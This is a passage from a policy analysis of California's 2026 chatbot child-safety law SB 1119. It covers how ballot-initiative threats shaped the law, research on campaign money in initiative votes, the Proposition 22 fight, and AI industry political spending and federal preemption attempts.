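Penalties are higher under SB 1119, though the two texts count violations differently. Its penalties go to whichever prosecutor brings the case, which gives local prosecutors a financial reason to act. The merged measure would have left enforcement of its new duties to one elected official with many other priorities.

### Who can sue under SB 1119

Public prosecutors, who include the attorney general and district attorneys, can sue over any violation. A child who suffers actual harm can sue too, and a parent or guardian can do so on the child's behalf. These private suits cover five duties:

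- keeping a crisis-response protocol
- providing usage reminders and similar safeguards
- setting the default limits and parental controls
- telling the child that he or she is talking to an AI
- taking reasonable measures against harmful outputs

The law doesn't let a family sue a company for failing to check ages, assess risks or commission an audit, or for targeting a child with advertising. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A family that wins receives its actual damages and attorney's fees, and it can ask for a court order.

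Suppose a court found that a chatbot company had committed 20 violations that cost one child $400,000 in medical care and other losses. Common Sense Media's initiative would have entitled the family to $1.2 million, and SB 1119 entitles it to $400,000 if the violations concern the five duties. Under the merged measure, the family could have claimed nothing for a breach of the new duties, though it could still have sued under SB 243 or other laws. The remedies in SB 1119 add to those in other laws, so a suit like the Raines' doesn't depend on it.

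SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 in damages per violation. The newer law, SB 1119, replaces SB 243's special duties toward minors with more demanding ones, but a child who sues over the new duties has no guaranteed minimum.

The replacement also seems to leave a six-month gap. The repeal has no delayed date, so it should take effect with most other new laws on January 1, 2027, but the main duties toward children begin on July 1. In between, companies would have no specific duty to remind minors to take breaks or to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for them. SB 243's suicide protocol stays in force, as does its rule that a chatbot people might mistake for a human must identify itself as artificial. Legislators could close the gap with a short bill in early 2027, since amending SB 1119 takes only a majority vote. If they do nothing,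 the gap will be harmless as long as companies keep their current safeguards.

### Did the threat of a vote produce the law?

The strongest evidence that the merged measure influenced SB 1119 is their shared wording. Both require companies to test their safety controls on "representative samples of child users and parents" and to stop chatbots from soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Their crisis-response protocols have nearly the same parts. The bill's drafters almost certainly worked from the measure's January text, which fits the assembly committee's account of how the bill came about.

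The sponsors had also openly offered to bargain, saying that a law could take the measure's place. Common Sense Media promised to protect children "by quick action in the legislature or by the voters in November". Lehane and Steyer both said they might withdraw the measure if legislators moved quickly, according to MEXC. Legislators did move quickly, and Padilla introduced his bill on February 17, 39 days after the merger. The timing is limited evidence that the offer prompted the bill, because members introduce a large share of the year's proposals just before the deadline for new bills, which was three days later.

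The sponsors' threat of a ballot measure had lost most of its force long before the law passed. A senate committee was due to hear SB 1119 on April 21, four days after the state's recommended deadline for submitting signatures for a sample check, and nobody was collecting signatures. If fear of the ballot had been the main reason for the bill, legislators could have dropped or weakened it in the summer without facing a measure in November. The sponsors could have returned in 2028, but a vote two years away would have put little pressure on legislators. In 2018, by contrast, the legislature passed the privacy law on the last day that its proponent could withdraw a measure with enough signatures for the ballot.

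The merged measure also can't explain why SB 1119 went further than it by letting harmed children sue over the law's new duties, setting time limits by default and covering psychological harm. In Gerber's model, legislators concede just enough to make a petition not worth its cost, so they never give proponents more than they asked for. Legislators probably had little reason to fear that Common Sense Media would return to its stricter original measure, which was technically still open for signatures until June 24. Without OpenAI's money, that measure had little chance of reaching the ballot, and Common Sense Media had endorsed the bill in March. The simpler explanation is that Padilla and Bauer-Kahan wanted strict rules. Each had carried a chatbot bill in 2025 before anyone filed an initiative, and Bauer-Kahan responded to the merger by saying that "the legislature's role remains unchanged".

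Newsom had his own reasons to sign SB 1119. He had objected that AB 1064 might amount to a ban, and he had promised to work on another bill. SB 1119 has no ban, so he could sign it without changing his mind.

Events outside the legislature added to the pressure to act. By March at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, and the company had disclosed that more than a million users a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, according to EPIC. Legislators named the law after Raine, whose case had been in the news since August 2025, and his death would have given them a reason to act even without a petition.

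The initiative may have mattered most through its effect on OpenAI. In 2025 the company lobbied against AB 1064 and, as Forlini reported, argued that state AI laws would confuse and burden companies. In January 2026 it publicly agreed to age checks, audits and parental controls, which would have made it awkward to oppose the same measures in a bill a few weeks later. O'Leary's August letter presented SB 1119 as building on the company's "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". If Common Sense Media had not filed in October, OpenAI would have had no reason to file a rival initiative in December or to settle in January.

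OpenAI could still have changed course without the petition. It was facing lawsuits from families, and Forlini describes its work on the bill as part of a wider shift from fighting state laws to shaping them. A company that expects a law anyway has reason to help write it. But the petition best explains when OpenAI committed and how specific the commitment was, because the window for amending its filing was about to close and the two sides had to agree on a complete text.

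## Whether the leverage favours AI firms or safety advocates

In California's dispute over chatbot rules, both sides gained from the threat of a popular vote. Common Sense Media got OpenAI to accept audits and age checks, while filing a rival measure helped OpenAI avoid a ban and large damages. Researchers disagree about whether such threats typically favour safety advocates or AI firms.

The argument that initiatives favor AI firms rests on four claims:

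- Getting a measure onto the ballot costs millions of dollars, which firms have and most advocates don't.
- Campaign money changes how people vote.
- A firm can file a rival measure to dilute or cancel the original.
- A firm can keep paying lawyers and campaigners until a poorer proponent gives up.

The argument that they favor safety advocates rests on three:

- Most voters want stricter AI rules than legislators have passed.
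- Voters tend to refuse companies that ask them for favors.
- A public fight damages a company's reputation, so the company will concede something to avoid one.

Whether popular votes favour AI firms depends on how the firms' influence over those votes compares with their influence in the legislature. Matsusaka (2003), in *Subversion of the Many by the Few*, thought it obvious that organized and wealthy groups have an advantage over the unorganized majority in both settings, and asked whether the initiative makes that advantage larger or smaller. For example, a company that wins half its ballot fights has lost influence if it used to win 80 percent of its fights in the legislature.

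Matsusaka tested this with state and local budgets from 1987 to 2000. Governments in initiative states spent about $178 less per person, and polls over the same period found majorities in favor of smaller government, so he concluded that the initiative served the majority. Apart from Berry's doubts about such spending comparisons, the result doesn't show whether voters or business got their way, because many business groups also want lower taxes.

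### Which groups win votes

Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* compares economic groups, such as industries and trade associations, with citizen groups that rely on broad membership. She surveyed interest groups and collected campaign finance records from 168 campaigns in eight states, according to UC San Diego's press release about the book, *Well-Heeled Interest Groups Usually Don't Succeed in Buying Elections* (1999). Among 57 measures from 1988 to 1992, voters passed 31 percent of the initiatives with mainly economic backers and 50 percent of those with citizen backers. Economic groups put about 68 percent of their resources into opposing initiatives.

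An earlier study of hers examined contributions for and against 31 California initiatives between 1988 and 1990. *How Interest Groups Use the Initiative Process in California*, a brief from the Public Policy Institute of California, breaks the results down by who was on each side.

| Main supporters | Main opponents | Initiatives that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen groups | Economic groups | 64% |
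| Citizen groups | Citizen groups | 43% |
| Economic groups | Citizen groups | 29% |
| Economic groups | Economic groups | 20% |

Common Sense Media's October 2025 initiative would have belonged in the top row if it had reached the ballot against the AI companies' opposition. A measure that one AI company sponsored and another fought would belong in the bottom row. But the 31 initiatives average about eight per row, so one different result would typically move a row's figure by about 12 percentage points.

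Economic groups spent about $77 million against initiatives in those three years, and citizen groups spent about $4 million. Yet the measures they opposed failed at nearly the same rate, 58 percent for economic groups and 59 percent for citizen groups. Either the money achieved very little, or economic groups spent it on the measures that were most likely to pass otherwise.

Passage rates alone can't settle that question, because groups choose which campaigns to take on. An industry that asks voters for a special exemption is making an unpopular request, and it may lose even if all its spending helps. Gerber also suggested that heavy industry spending can backfire by making voters suspicious of the measure.

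### What campaign money buys

de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2010), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, tried to separate the effect of money from the popularity of the measure. They collected data on 329 California propositions from 1976 to 2004. Their first analysis, which followed the usual method, found that each additional $1 million in opposition lowered a measure's chance of passing by about 4 points, while money in support did almost nothing. Many earlier researchers had reported the same imbalance, and some found it reassuring, because it implied that a rich group could defend existing law but could not buy a new one.

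The three researchers thought the usual method was misleading. Supporters have little reason to spend on a measure that is sure to win, so they spend most when it is at risk of losing. Their spending is therefore correlated with defeat even if it helps the measure.

To get around this, the researchers needed something that affects how much money a campaign raises without directly affecting how people vote. They chose the size of an initiative's economic gains and losses and how concentrated these were in a few industries. Three industries that stand to gain hundreds of millions of dollars will pay for a campaign, whereas thousands of small businesses with a little to gain each will mostly leave the funding to others. Each researcher independently scored every measure. They used the scores to predict spending, and the predicted spending to estimate a measure's chance of passing. They limited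 this analysis to the 137 measures that citizens or groups had put on the ballot by petition.

Spending by both supporters and opponents affected whether measures passed. Another $100,000 raised the chance of passing by about 1.5 percentage points when added to the average $3.6 million in support, and lowered it by about 1.9 points when added to the average $2.4 million in opposition. The difference between the two effects was too small to be statistically reliable. These are 1982–84 dollars, so $100,000 is more than $300,000 today. The estimates apply only to small changes around the average, because the researchers assumed that each additional dollar matters less than the one before.

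The result for supporters is the less secure of the two, as the researchers' own checks make clear:

| Sample and outcome | Money in support | Money in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| All 137 measures, chance of passing | Helped | Hurt |
| Measures from 1976 to 1989 | Helped | Hurt |
| Measures from 1990 to 2004 | No clear effect | Hurt |
| Presidential election years | No clear effect | No clear effect |
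| All 137 measures, share of the vote | No clear effect | Hurt |
| Share of the vote, results between 35% and 65% | Helped | Hurt |

Some of these samples are small, so "no clear effect" may mean only that there was too little data to detect one. De Figueiredo and colleagues speculated that in presidential years the national campaign overshadows everything else. Californians' next chance to vote on a chatbot initiative is likely to be in 2028, a presidential year, when both sides' spending might have less effect.

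Their method assumes that gains to an industry affect the vote only through the money the industry raises, but voters may dislike a measure because it enriches a few companies. If so, the measures with the most supporting money would also be the ones voters most distrust, and the estimates would understate the money's effect on the vote.

The study also compared early Field Poll figures for 34 initiatives from 1998 to 2004 with the election results. Where supporters spent more than twice as much as opponents, average support slipped from 55 percent to 50 percent by election day. Where opponents outspent supporters by the same margin, it fell from 51 percent to 40 percent. Proposition 64, which limited lawsuits over unfair business practices, passed in 2004 even though only 21 percent of voters favored it in the first poll. That could give some encouragement to AI companies that want to limit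 a private right of action.

Gerber's passage rates and these estimates are compatible, because companies ask for things that voters don't much like and campaign money makes up for part of that lack of support. The claims that voters resist narrow requests and that campaign money changes votes both hold up reasonably well, the second especially for a firm that wants to stop a measure.

### Does business gain overall?

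Business groups spend more on ballot measures than any other kind of group. Matsusaka (2023), in *Is Direct Democracy Good or Bad for Corporations and Unions?*, classified every state-level initiative from 1904 to 2021 and found that antibusiness initiatives were more common than probusiness ones. In California from 2000 to 2020, business groups opposed initiatives more often than they supported them. According to the abstract of an earlier version, posted on Election Law Blog, businesses were much less likely to gain favorable laws from citizens' initiatives than from proposals that started in the legislature.

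That is good evidence for the advocates' side, but it has a large gap. Matsusaka counted measures, so a minor restriction on business weighs as much as a major exemption. More important for bargaining, the count includes only initiatives that voters decided. It therefore leaves out the 2018 soda tax deal, in which the beverage industry got what it wanted by withdrawing a measure. Gerber's press release covers this kind of influence. She found that laws in initiative states were sometimes closer to what economic groups wanted and sometimes closer to what citizen groups wanted, and concluded that both kinds of group use the threat of an initiative.

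The studies of elections probably make companies look weaker than they are, because a company can lose most of the popular votes it calls for and still gain from the few occasions when it has something to trade with legislators.

### Proposition 22

California's fight over ride-hailing drivers is the best-known case of companies bypassing legislators by going to voters, and it illustrates most of the arguments that the leverage favours firms. In 2018 the state supreme court adopted a strict test of who counts as an employee, and in 2019 the legislature wrote it into law as AB 5. Under the test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent trade. Uber and Lyft treated their drivers as contractors, which saved them the cost of overtime, unemployment insurance and other benefits.

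The companies offered guaranteed minimum earnings and some benefits in exchange for an exemption from AB 5. In August 2019, while the bill was still before the legislature, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash each pledged $30 million to a ballot campaign in case the talks failed. Legislators passed the bill without the exemption, and Newsom signed it in September. The companies filed their initiative the next month.

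In Gerber's spatial model, the legislators should have conceded enough to stop a threat of this size. They may have expected voters to side with the drivers or cared more about the unions that wanted the bill. Labor unions regularly support the Democrats who control the legislature, so conceding would also have hurt them politically.

Proposition 22 exempted app-based drivers from AB 5. It also guaranteed them 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on trips, but not for time spent waiting, and payments toward expenses and health insurance. Companies that only wanted to cancel a labor law would have had no reason to offer these benefits. The companies behind the measure probably offered them because, as in the model, the median voter had to prefer the measure to AB 5.

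The companies raised about $205 million, more than ten times as much as their opponents, who were mostly unions. The measure led by only a few points in polls that fall, with many people undecided. It won by 58.6 to 41.4 percent.

Money surely helped, but it is hard to say how much. The companies spent more than $70 million in the dollars that de Figueiredo and colleagues used, and only 2 percent of the campaigns in their data spent $20 million or more, so their estimates don't cover spending this high. The companies also had advantages besides money. Millions of Californians used their services and could see messages about the measure in the apps. In August 2020 a court ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers, and both said they would suspend service in the state, but an appeals court put the order on hold at the last moment. Voters who relied on the apps then had a reason to think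 that AB 5 might make them worse off.

Most voters may simply have preferred the measure. Many drivers said they liked choosing their own hours, and AB 5 may have gone further than the median voter wanted. But the result could look the same if $205 million of advertising had persuaded people who would otherwise have voted no.

The courts took nearly four years to settle the legal challenge to the measure. In August 2021 a trial judge held it unconstitutional, mainly because the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over workers' compensation and the measure took drivers out of that system. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in March 2023 but struck out a part that would have restricted the legislature's power over collective bargaining by drivers. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure unanimously in July 2024. The measure had stayed in effect during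 the appeals, so the companies faced little more than legal fees and uncertainty from the opponents' lawsuit. Legislators can amend the measure only with a seven-eighths vote in each house.

Uber's shares rose by more than 10 percent on the day after the vote, adding several billion dollars to the company's value. Part of the gain came from a general rise in the market, but even a tenth of it would have exceeded everything the companies spent. A petition is therefore much easier to justify for a firm with billions at stake than for an advocacy group, which gets no money back if it wins.

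An AI company could repeat the ride-hailing companies' strategy only under similar conditions. Those companies wanted the same thing and paid for the campaign together, the law they attacked may have gone further than most voters wanted, and they could credibly say that customers would lose a service they used every week. Polls in 2025 and 2026 found majorities for more AI regulation, so a company that asked Californians to repeal SB 1119 would start in a much worse position.

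### AI money in 2026

AI companies and their investors have put a lot of money into politics, though mostly into candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups before the November election. That is less than the two sides raised for Proposition 22 and about half of what opponents spent on California's billionaire tax. The companies could afford more, but they would have to multiply their spending to fight several statewide measures on that scale.

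The best-known recipient is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. The network planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

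Its main opponent is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave $20 million to the associated nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not go toward electing or defeating any candidate. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to Public First.

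By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At California's 2024 price, that would pay for signatures to put nine initiated statutes on the ballot. Firms are therefore no longer the only ones who can afford a petition, since this part of the safety movement can too. People like Oldham, the volunteers in Ohio, and most parents' groups still cannot.

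Neither network appears to have made ballot measures a priority. Both put their money mainly into congressional races, where AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. These totals would not include donations to state ballot committees, so they don't rule them out. The clearest example of AI money behind a statewide measure is still OpenAI's $10 million pledge for the merged chatbot initiative. Anthropic's conditions rule out spending its money on candidate elections, but Public First Action could perhaps spend it on a ballot measure if it counted the campaign as policy work.

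The congressional results are only a rough guide to how voters react to AI money. In New York's 12th District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety bill, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a winner who favoured light regulation. In South Carolina, super PACs tied to the same network spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won.

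Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but Democrats did well in general that night, so AI money may not have been the reason. The networks' own behavior is stronger evidence. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told him the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

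Voters were at least as hostile in the one kind of AI-related measure that did reach the ballot. They sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local votes on November 3 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for industrial projects. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A company that sponsored an AI measure in this climate would have to expect opponents to name it in their advertisements.

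Whether a public fight over a ballot measure would hurt an AI company depends on what it sells. OpenAI depends on parents and schools trusting ChatGPT, while a company that sells chips or computing to other businesses has less to lose. Uber and Lyft fought a long public battle with their drivers' unions and kept their customers, so the claim that such fights damage a company's reputation is true of some firms but weak as a general rule.

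### Firms that disagree

AI firms did not act as one player in 2026, though the first argument treats them as one. OpenAI's president funded a network, and Anthropic funded opposition to it. Anthropic wants governments to be able to verify safety claims, impose civil penalties and, if necessary, block the release of dangerous models. It would have to follow such rules itself, but they may cost it less than they would cost its competitors because it already does much of the testing.

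Even companies that all oppose a ballot measure have trouble paying for a joint campaign against it. Suppose a measure would cost the industry $300 million, spread evenly over five companies, and a $40 million campaign would reduce its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The campaign would save the industry an expected $60 million but each company only $12 million, so none of them would pay for it alone. The ride-hailing companies solved this problem by splitting the cost. AI companies would find that harder, because a rule that hurts one of them may help another.

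Being rich also helps less in bargaining than in voting. Take the earlier example in which the law stands at 3 on the strictness scale, a safety group's measure at 9 has a 60 percent chance, and a campaign costs each side 1 point. An equal split of the saving gives a law at 6.6. Now the industry prepares a much bigger campaign, which would cut the measure's chance to 40 percent:

| Cost of the bigger campaign to the industry | Laws both sides prefer to a vote | Equal split |
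|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 to 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 to 7.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 4.4 to 8.4 | 6.4 |

If the campaign costs the industry 3 points, the industry gains almost nothing, because the side with the costlier campaign gets a worse deal. The bigger campaign is worthwhile only for a firm so rich, or with so much at stake, that the expense hardly matters, which is true of some AI companies.

Filing a rival measure, as OpenAI did in December 2025, is a cheaper tactic, but it would work less well against a group that can afford to explain to voters how little the rival measure changes.

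A company can also outlast an opponent by funding it. The merged chatbot measure depended on OpenAI's money, so Common Sense Media could hardly have continued it alone.

### Conditions that favor each side

Firms do best when a legislature has gone further than voters want, as may have happened with AB 5, and when the companies agree with one another and sell something people would miss. They also do well when they can offer to drop an unrelated threat in exchange for what they want, as the beverage industry did. They have an advantage, too, on provisions that few voters follow. A ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm is easy to defend in a short advertisement, but rules on who may sue or how often auditors visit are not, so a company can fight over those rules while praising the bill as a whole.

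Safety advocates have the most leverage when legislators lag behind a clear majority of voters and the harm is easy to picture. They need to have the signatures or the money to collect them early, which in California means before spring. Their position is stronger still when one large company wants to be seen supporting the rules, because that company then has a reason not to fund the opposition.

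At the end of 2026, most conditions favour advocates on children's chatbots, provided that somebody with money takes their side. Such backing matters most for rules that would bind every AI developer. Public First Action could afford a petition for strict rules on the most powerful models, but legislators could be sure that it would go ahead over Anthropic's objections only if enough of its budget (half or less) came from people with no stake in the industry.

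## What the compromises contain and how long they last

California's 2018 laws on privacy and soda taxes each replaced an initiative that its proponent withdrew. SB 1119, the 2026 chatbot law, is less directly tied to an initiative. Its drafters borrowed from the text of the merged measure, but the sponsors had shelved that measure months earlier. The three laws differ most in how much of the initiative they kept.

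| | Privacy (AB 375) | Soda taxes (AB 1838) | Chatbots (SB 1119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance kept | Most of the consumer rights | None | Most of the safety duties |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Loss of sales tax revenue | Public prosecutors |
| Right to sue | Security breaches only | None | Actual harm, for five duties |
| Exemptions | Most small companies | Four existing city taxes | Companies that bar minors |
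| Delay before taking effect | 18 months | None | Ten months, longer for audits |
| Limits on local law | No local rules on data sales | No new soda taxes until 2031 | None |

The privacy and chatbot laws cover the same subjects as the initiatives that preceded them. In both, companies accepted new duties, public officials do most of the enforcement, and individuals can sue over only part of the law. The initiatives' sponsors agreed to narrow the right to sue at different stages. Mactaggart gave up a broad right to sue in negotiations with legislators in the last week before the deadline. Common Sense Media gave up large damages when it merged its measure with OpenAI's, and legislators later restored part of what it had conceded. The 2026 deal between Uber and the trial lawyers is similar in that each side dropped the provision the other feared most.

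Both laws also contain delays and exemptions, but these are weaker evidence of bargaining because legislators often add them to bills that no initiative threatens. Two of the three laws limit what cities and counties can do. That limit was the industry's only goal in the soda tax deal, and in the privacy law it spared companies from facing different rules in each city. SB 1119 has no such clause, so a city could try to add its own chatbot rules. The soda tax deal is the only one of the three in which the two sides traded one subject for another.

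### Why legislators and companies often prefer a statute

Under Article II, section 10(c) of the California constitution, the legislature can amend or repeal a voter-approved statute only if voters approve the change, unless the statute itself allows changes without their approval. Whoever writes an initiative therefore decides how easily later legislatures can change it.

| Text | Votes needed to amend (of 80 in the assembly and 40 in the senate) | Can legislators weaken it? |
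|---|---|---|
| SB 1119 | 41 and 21 | Yes |
| Proposition 24 on privacy | 41 and 21 | Only if the change furthers its purposes |
| Merged chatbot measure | 54 and 27 | Only if the change furthers its purposes |
| Proposition 22 on app-based drivers | 70 and 35 | Only if the change furthers its purposes |

The merged chatbot measure would have allowed amendments consistent with its aims by a two-thirds vote and the governor's signature, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. Any 27 assembly members or 14 senators could therefore have blocked an amendment. Two-thirds of each house can normally override a veto, but a clause requiring the governor's signature could be read as removing that power.

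Courts enforce the requirement that amendments further a measure's purposes. Proposition 103, a 1988 measure on insurance rates, let two-thirds of each house amend it on that condition. Legislators used that power to exempt one type of insurance from its rate rules, and in 1995 the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption because it worked against what voters had approved. The chatbot measure might have been harder for a court to judge. If legislators had replaced age estimation with some other method, a judge would have had to decide whether the change furthered children's safety.

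Legislators prefer statutes to ballot measures partly because they can fix mistakes and keep control of the subject. They can close the six-month gap in SB 1119's protections with an ordinary bill, whereas fixing a similar mistake in an approved measure without an amendment clause would require a statewide vote. Companies facing strict rules prefer statutes because they can lobby for changes every year, when few voters are watching. A company that likes the text wants it to be hard to change, so Uber and Lyft wrote Proposition 22 to require a seven-eighths vote in each house for the legislature to amend it.

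A proponent should ask for a stricter law to make up for this difference. In the earlier example, the law stood at 3 on the strictness scale, a safety group's measure at 9 had a 60 percent chance of passing, and an equal split gave a law at 6.6. That assumed the law would stay at 6.6. Suppose instead that both sides expect lobbying to loosen any statute by 1 point, while an approved measure would hold. The group should then ask for 7.6, so that the law ends up at 6.6. If only the companies expect the loosening, the two sides settle on 6.6 and the law drifts to 5.6, which is worth no more to the group than going to a vote.

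### How the 2018 deals held

The privacy law passed in June 2018 but did not take effect until January 2020, and companies used the interval to seek changes. The legislature amended it within three months and allowed enforcement by the attorney general to start as late as July 2020. In 2019 business groups backed bills to narrow the definition of personal information and to exempt customer loyalty programs. The most ambitious of them failed, though legislators exempted most data about employees for a year. A bill to strengthen the law by letting consumers sue over any violation also failed.

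So the bargain survived its first year mostly intact. But Mactaggart expected the companies to keep trying, and in September 2019, before the law took effect, he announced a second initiative. It qualified for the ballot as Proposition 24, and 56 percent of voters approved it in November 2020.

Proposition 24 let people correct the data that companies held about them and limit the use of sensitive data, such as health information or precise location. It created a state agency to write and enforce privacy rules and guaranteed it at least $10 million a year. It also ended companies' right to escape a penalty by fixing a violation within 30 days. Legislators can still amend the law by simple majority, but only in ways consistent with its aim of protecting privacy, so weakening its protections requires another popular vote.

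Mactaggart kept some of the 2018 concessions in the measure, even though he no longer needed legislators' agreement. Consumers can still sue only over security breaches, and the measure exempted more small companies than before. The ACLU of Northern California opposed it, partly because companies could still charge more to people who refuse to share their data. Mactaggart may have thought these were good rules, or he may have wanted to avoid a fight. The large technology companies spent almost nothing against the measure, but they might have opposed it more actively if it had let consumers sue over any violation.

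His return to the ballot cost several million dollars. A group that had spent all its money on the original petition could have complained about amendments but couldn't have threatened legislators with another one. Such a group takes a much greater risk when it accepts a statute that a later majority can weaken.

The beverage industry's bargain has partly failed. AB 1838 threatened any city that adopted a new soda tax with the loss of its sales tax revenue. In 2023 a state appeals court held that this penalty unlawfully punished charter cities, which include California's largest, for using powers the constitution gives them. Santa Cruz, whose 2018 tax the deal had stopped, won voter approval for a tax of 2 cents an ounce in November 2024. The industry had kept new taxes away for six years, and cities and counties without a charter's protection still can't pass one until 2031. Legislators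 kept their promise, but they had traded away a power that belonged partly to cities, and the cities' supporters were free to sue.

### When officials carry out a measure

Even a law that nobody amends may change little if officials don't write the detailed rules, pay for them and enforce them. Gerber and colleagues modeled this problem in 2004 with a game that starts the day after the election, when voters have approved a new policy by initiative but the old law is still in force.

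The legislature moves first and decides how much of the change to put into its instructions, from none to all of it. An agency then decides how much of those instructions to enforce. It can do less than the legislature asked but not more. Finally, the measure's supporters may notice that officials have fallen short, and if they do, they punish them, for example at the next election. If the change has no prohibitive cost, an official complies fully when

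distance between the measure and the official's own ideal point ≤ chance that supporters notice × size of the punishment

Suppose voters approve a measure at 8 on the strictness scale and the agency would prefer 5. The agency loses 3 points by complying fully and 10 points if it is punished. It will comply as long as supporters have at least a 30 percent chance of noticing a shortfall. If the chance is only 20 percent, it will enforce its own preferred rules and risk the punishment.

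In this model, either the legislature or the agency can block a measure alone if it prefers the old law to any change and faces little punishment. A legislature that wants most of the change can also end up stricter than it would like if its agency wants less, because the agency will use any leeway to stop short of what legislators want. When only the agency faces heavy punishment, legislators do best to order full compliance and rely on the threat of punishment to enforce it.

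Gerber and colleagues contrast two California measures. Proposition 140 of 1990 limited how long state legislators could serve. Nearly all legislators hated the limits, but they complied because the courts upheld the measure and everyone could see whether a legislator had left office on time. Proposition 227 replaced most bilingual education with teaching in English, and carrying it out depended on thousands of teachers and school officials. Districts that liked the change largely adopted it, but many others did not.

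They also prove that full compliance becomes less likely as more officials have to cooperate. If each of 20 officials independently has a 95 percent chance of complying fully, the chance that all 20 do is only 36 percent. A measure that 19 officials obey falls short of full compliance, as does one that everyone ignores, so this result is less gloomy than it first looks. Officials' choices are also rarely independent. For example, an inspector who knows that a prosecutor reads the reports will probably write better ones.

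The model is about measures that voters approved, but its logic extends to bargains. Legislators who passed a bill only to keep an initiative off the ballot may care as little about enforcing it as they would if voters had imposed it. The threat that moved them also ends when the proponent withdraws the initiative, and the main way left to punish weak enforcement is another petition.

### Audits and risk assessments for AI

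Parents can check whether a company follows some of SB 1119's rules, but almost nobody outside the company can check the others. If a chatbot keeps talking to a 14-year-old after an hour, the family can see it. A company must also complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, but the assessment stays in its own files. The law requires it to publish only a child safety policy with a "high-level description" of its protections, so outsiders might struggle to tell a careless assessment from a thorough one.

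Audits fall in between. The company hires and pays the auditor, and one of its officers vouches for the summary that goes to the attorney general, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs cause to see the full report, and the company may redact trade secrets before handing it over. This is awkward, because the best evidence of a problem might be in the part the attorney general hasn't seen.

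Three other features of the law make it likelier that somebody will notice a failure:

- By January 2028 the attorney general must set up a way for consumers to report incidents.
- Companies must accept reports from outsiders about risks to children.
- Companies must keep the full audit report for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years, so a family suing over one of the five duties might obtain it in court.

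The merged measure would have given the attorney general every full report, but it set no deadline for writing the rules that had to be in place before the audits. The model implies that an attorney general with little interest in the subject could have delayed the audits for years with little political damage. SB 1119 gives companies a date, January 1, 2029, that doesn't depend on anyone writing rules first.

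Proposition 24 is an example of this delay. It required the new privacy agency to write rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments by July 2022. The agency completed them in September 2025, and the largest companies don't have to certify their first audits until 2028, more than seven years after the vote. While drafting the rules, the agency narrowed those on automated decisions after business groups and Governor Newsom objected to their breadth.

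The agency was new and had to hire its staff. Mactaggart, by then a member of its board, had himself voted against an earlier draft because he thought it went too far. The delay therefore can't be explained simply as officials defying voters, but it fits the model's account of vague instructions. Proposition 24 spelled out the right to correct data but left the content of the audits to the agency, and the audits are the part that arrived late. People who draft future AI initiatives will probably face the same choice, because they can't write a technical testing standard that will still make sense five years later.

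### What Congress could undo

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law whether legislators or voters passed it, so Proposition 24's protection from the California legislature doesn't shield it from federal law. Congress and the White House have tried to override state AI laws several times since 2025. None of these attempts had produced a federal statute by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

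| Attempt | Status in early December 2026 | Exception for child safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Only in a late compromise, with conditions |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | In force | Only for proposals to Congress |
| KIDS Act, June 2026 | Passed the House | Keeps more protective state laws |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | In committee, under revision | Keeps laws protecting minors |

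The ten-year ban was part of a budget bill. Shortly before the vote, two Republican senators negotiated a five-year version that spared state laws on children's online safety unless they placed an undue burden on AI systems. Companies could have used that condition to challenge each of these laws in court. The compromise collapsed within days. That November, Republicans were looking for another bill to attach the idea to (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). An attempt to add it to the annual defense bill also failed (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation*).

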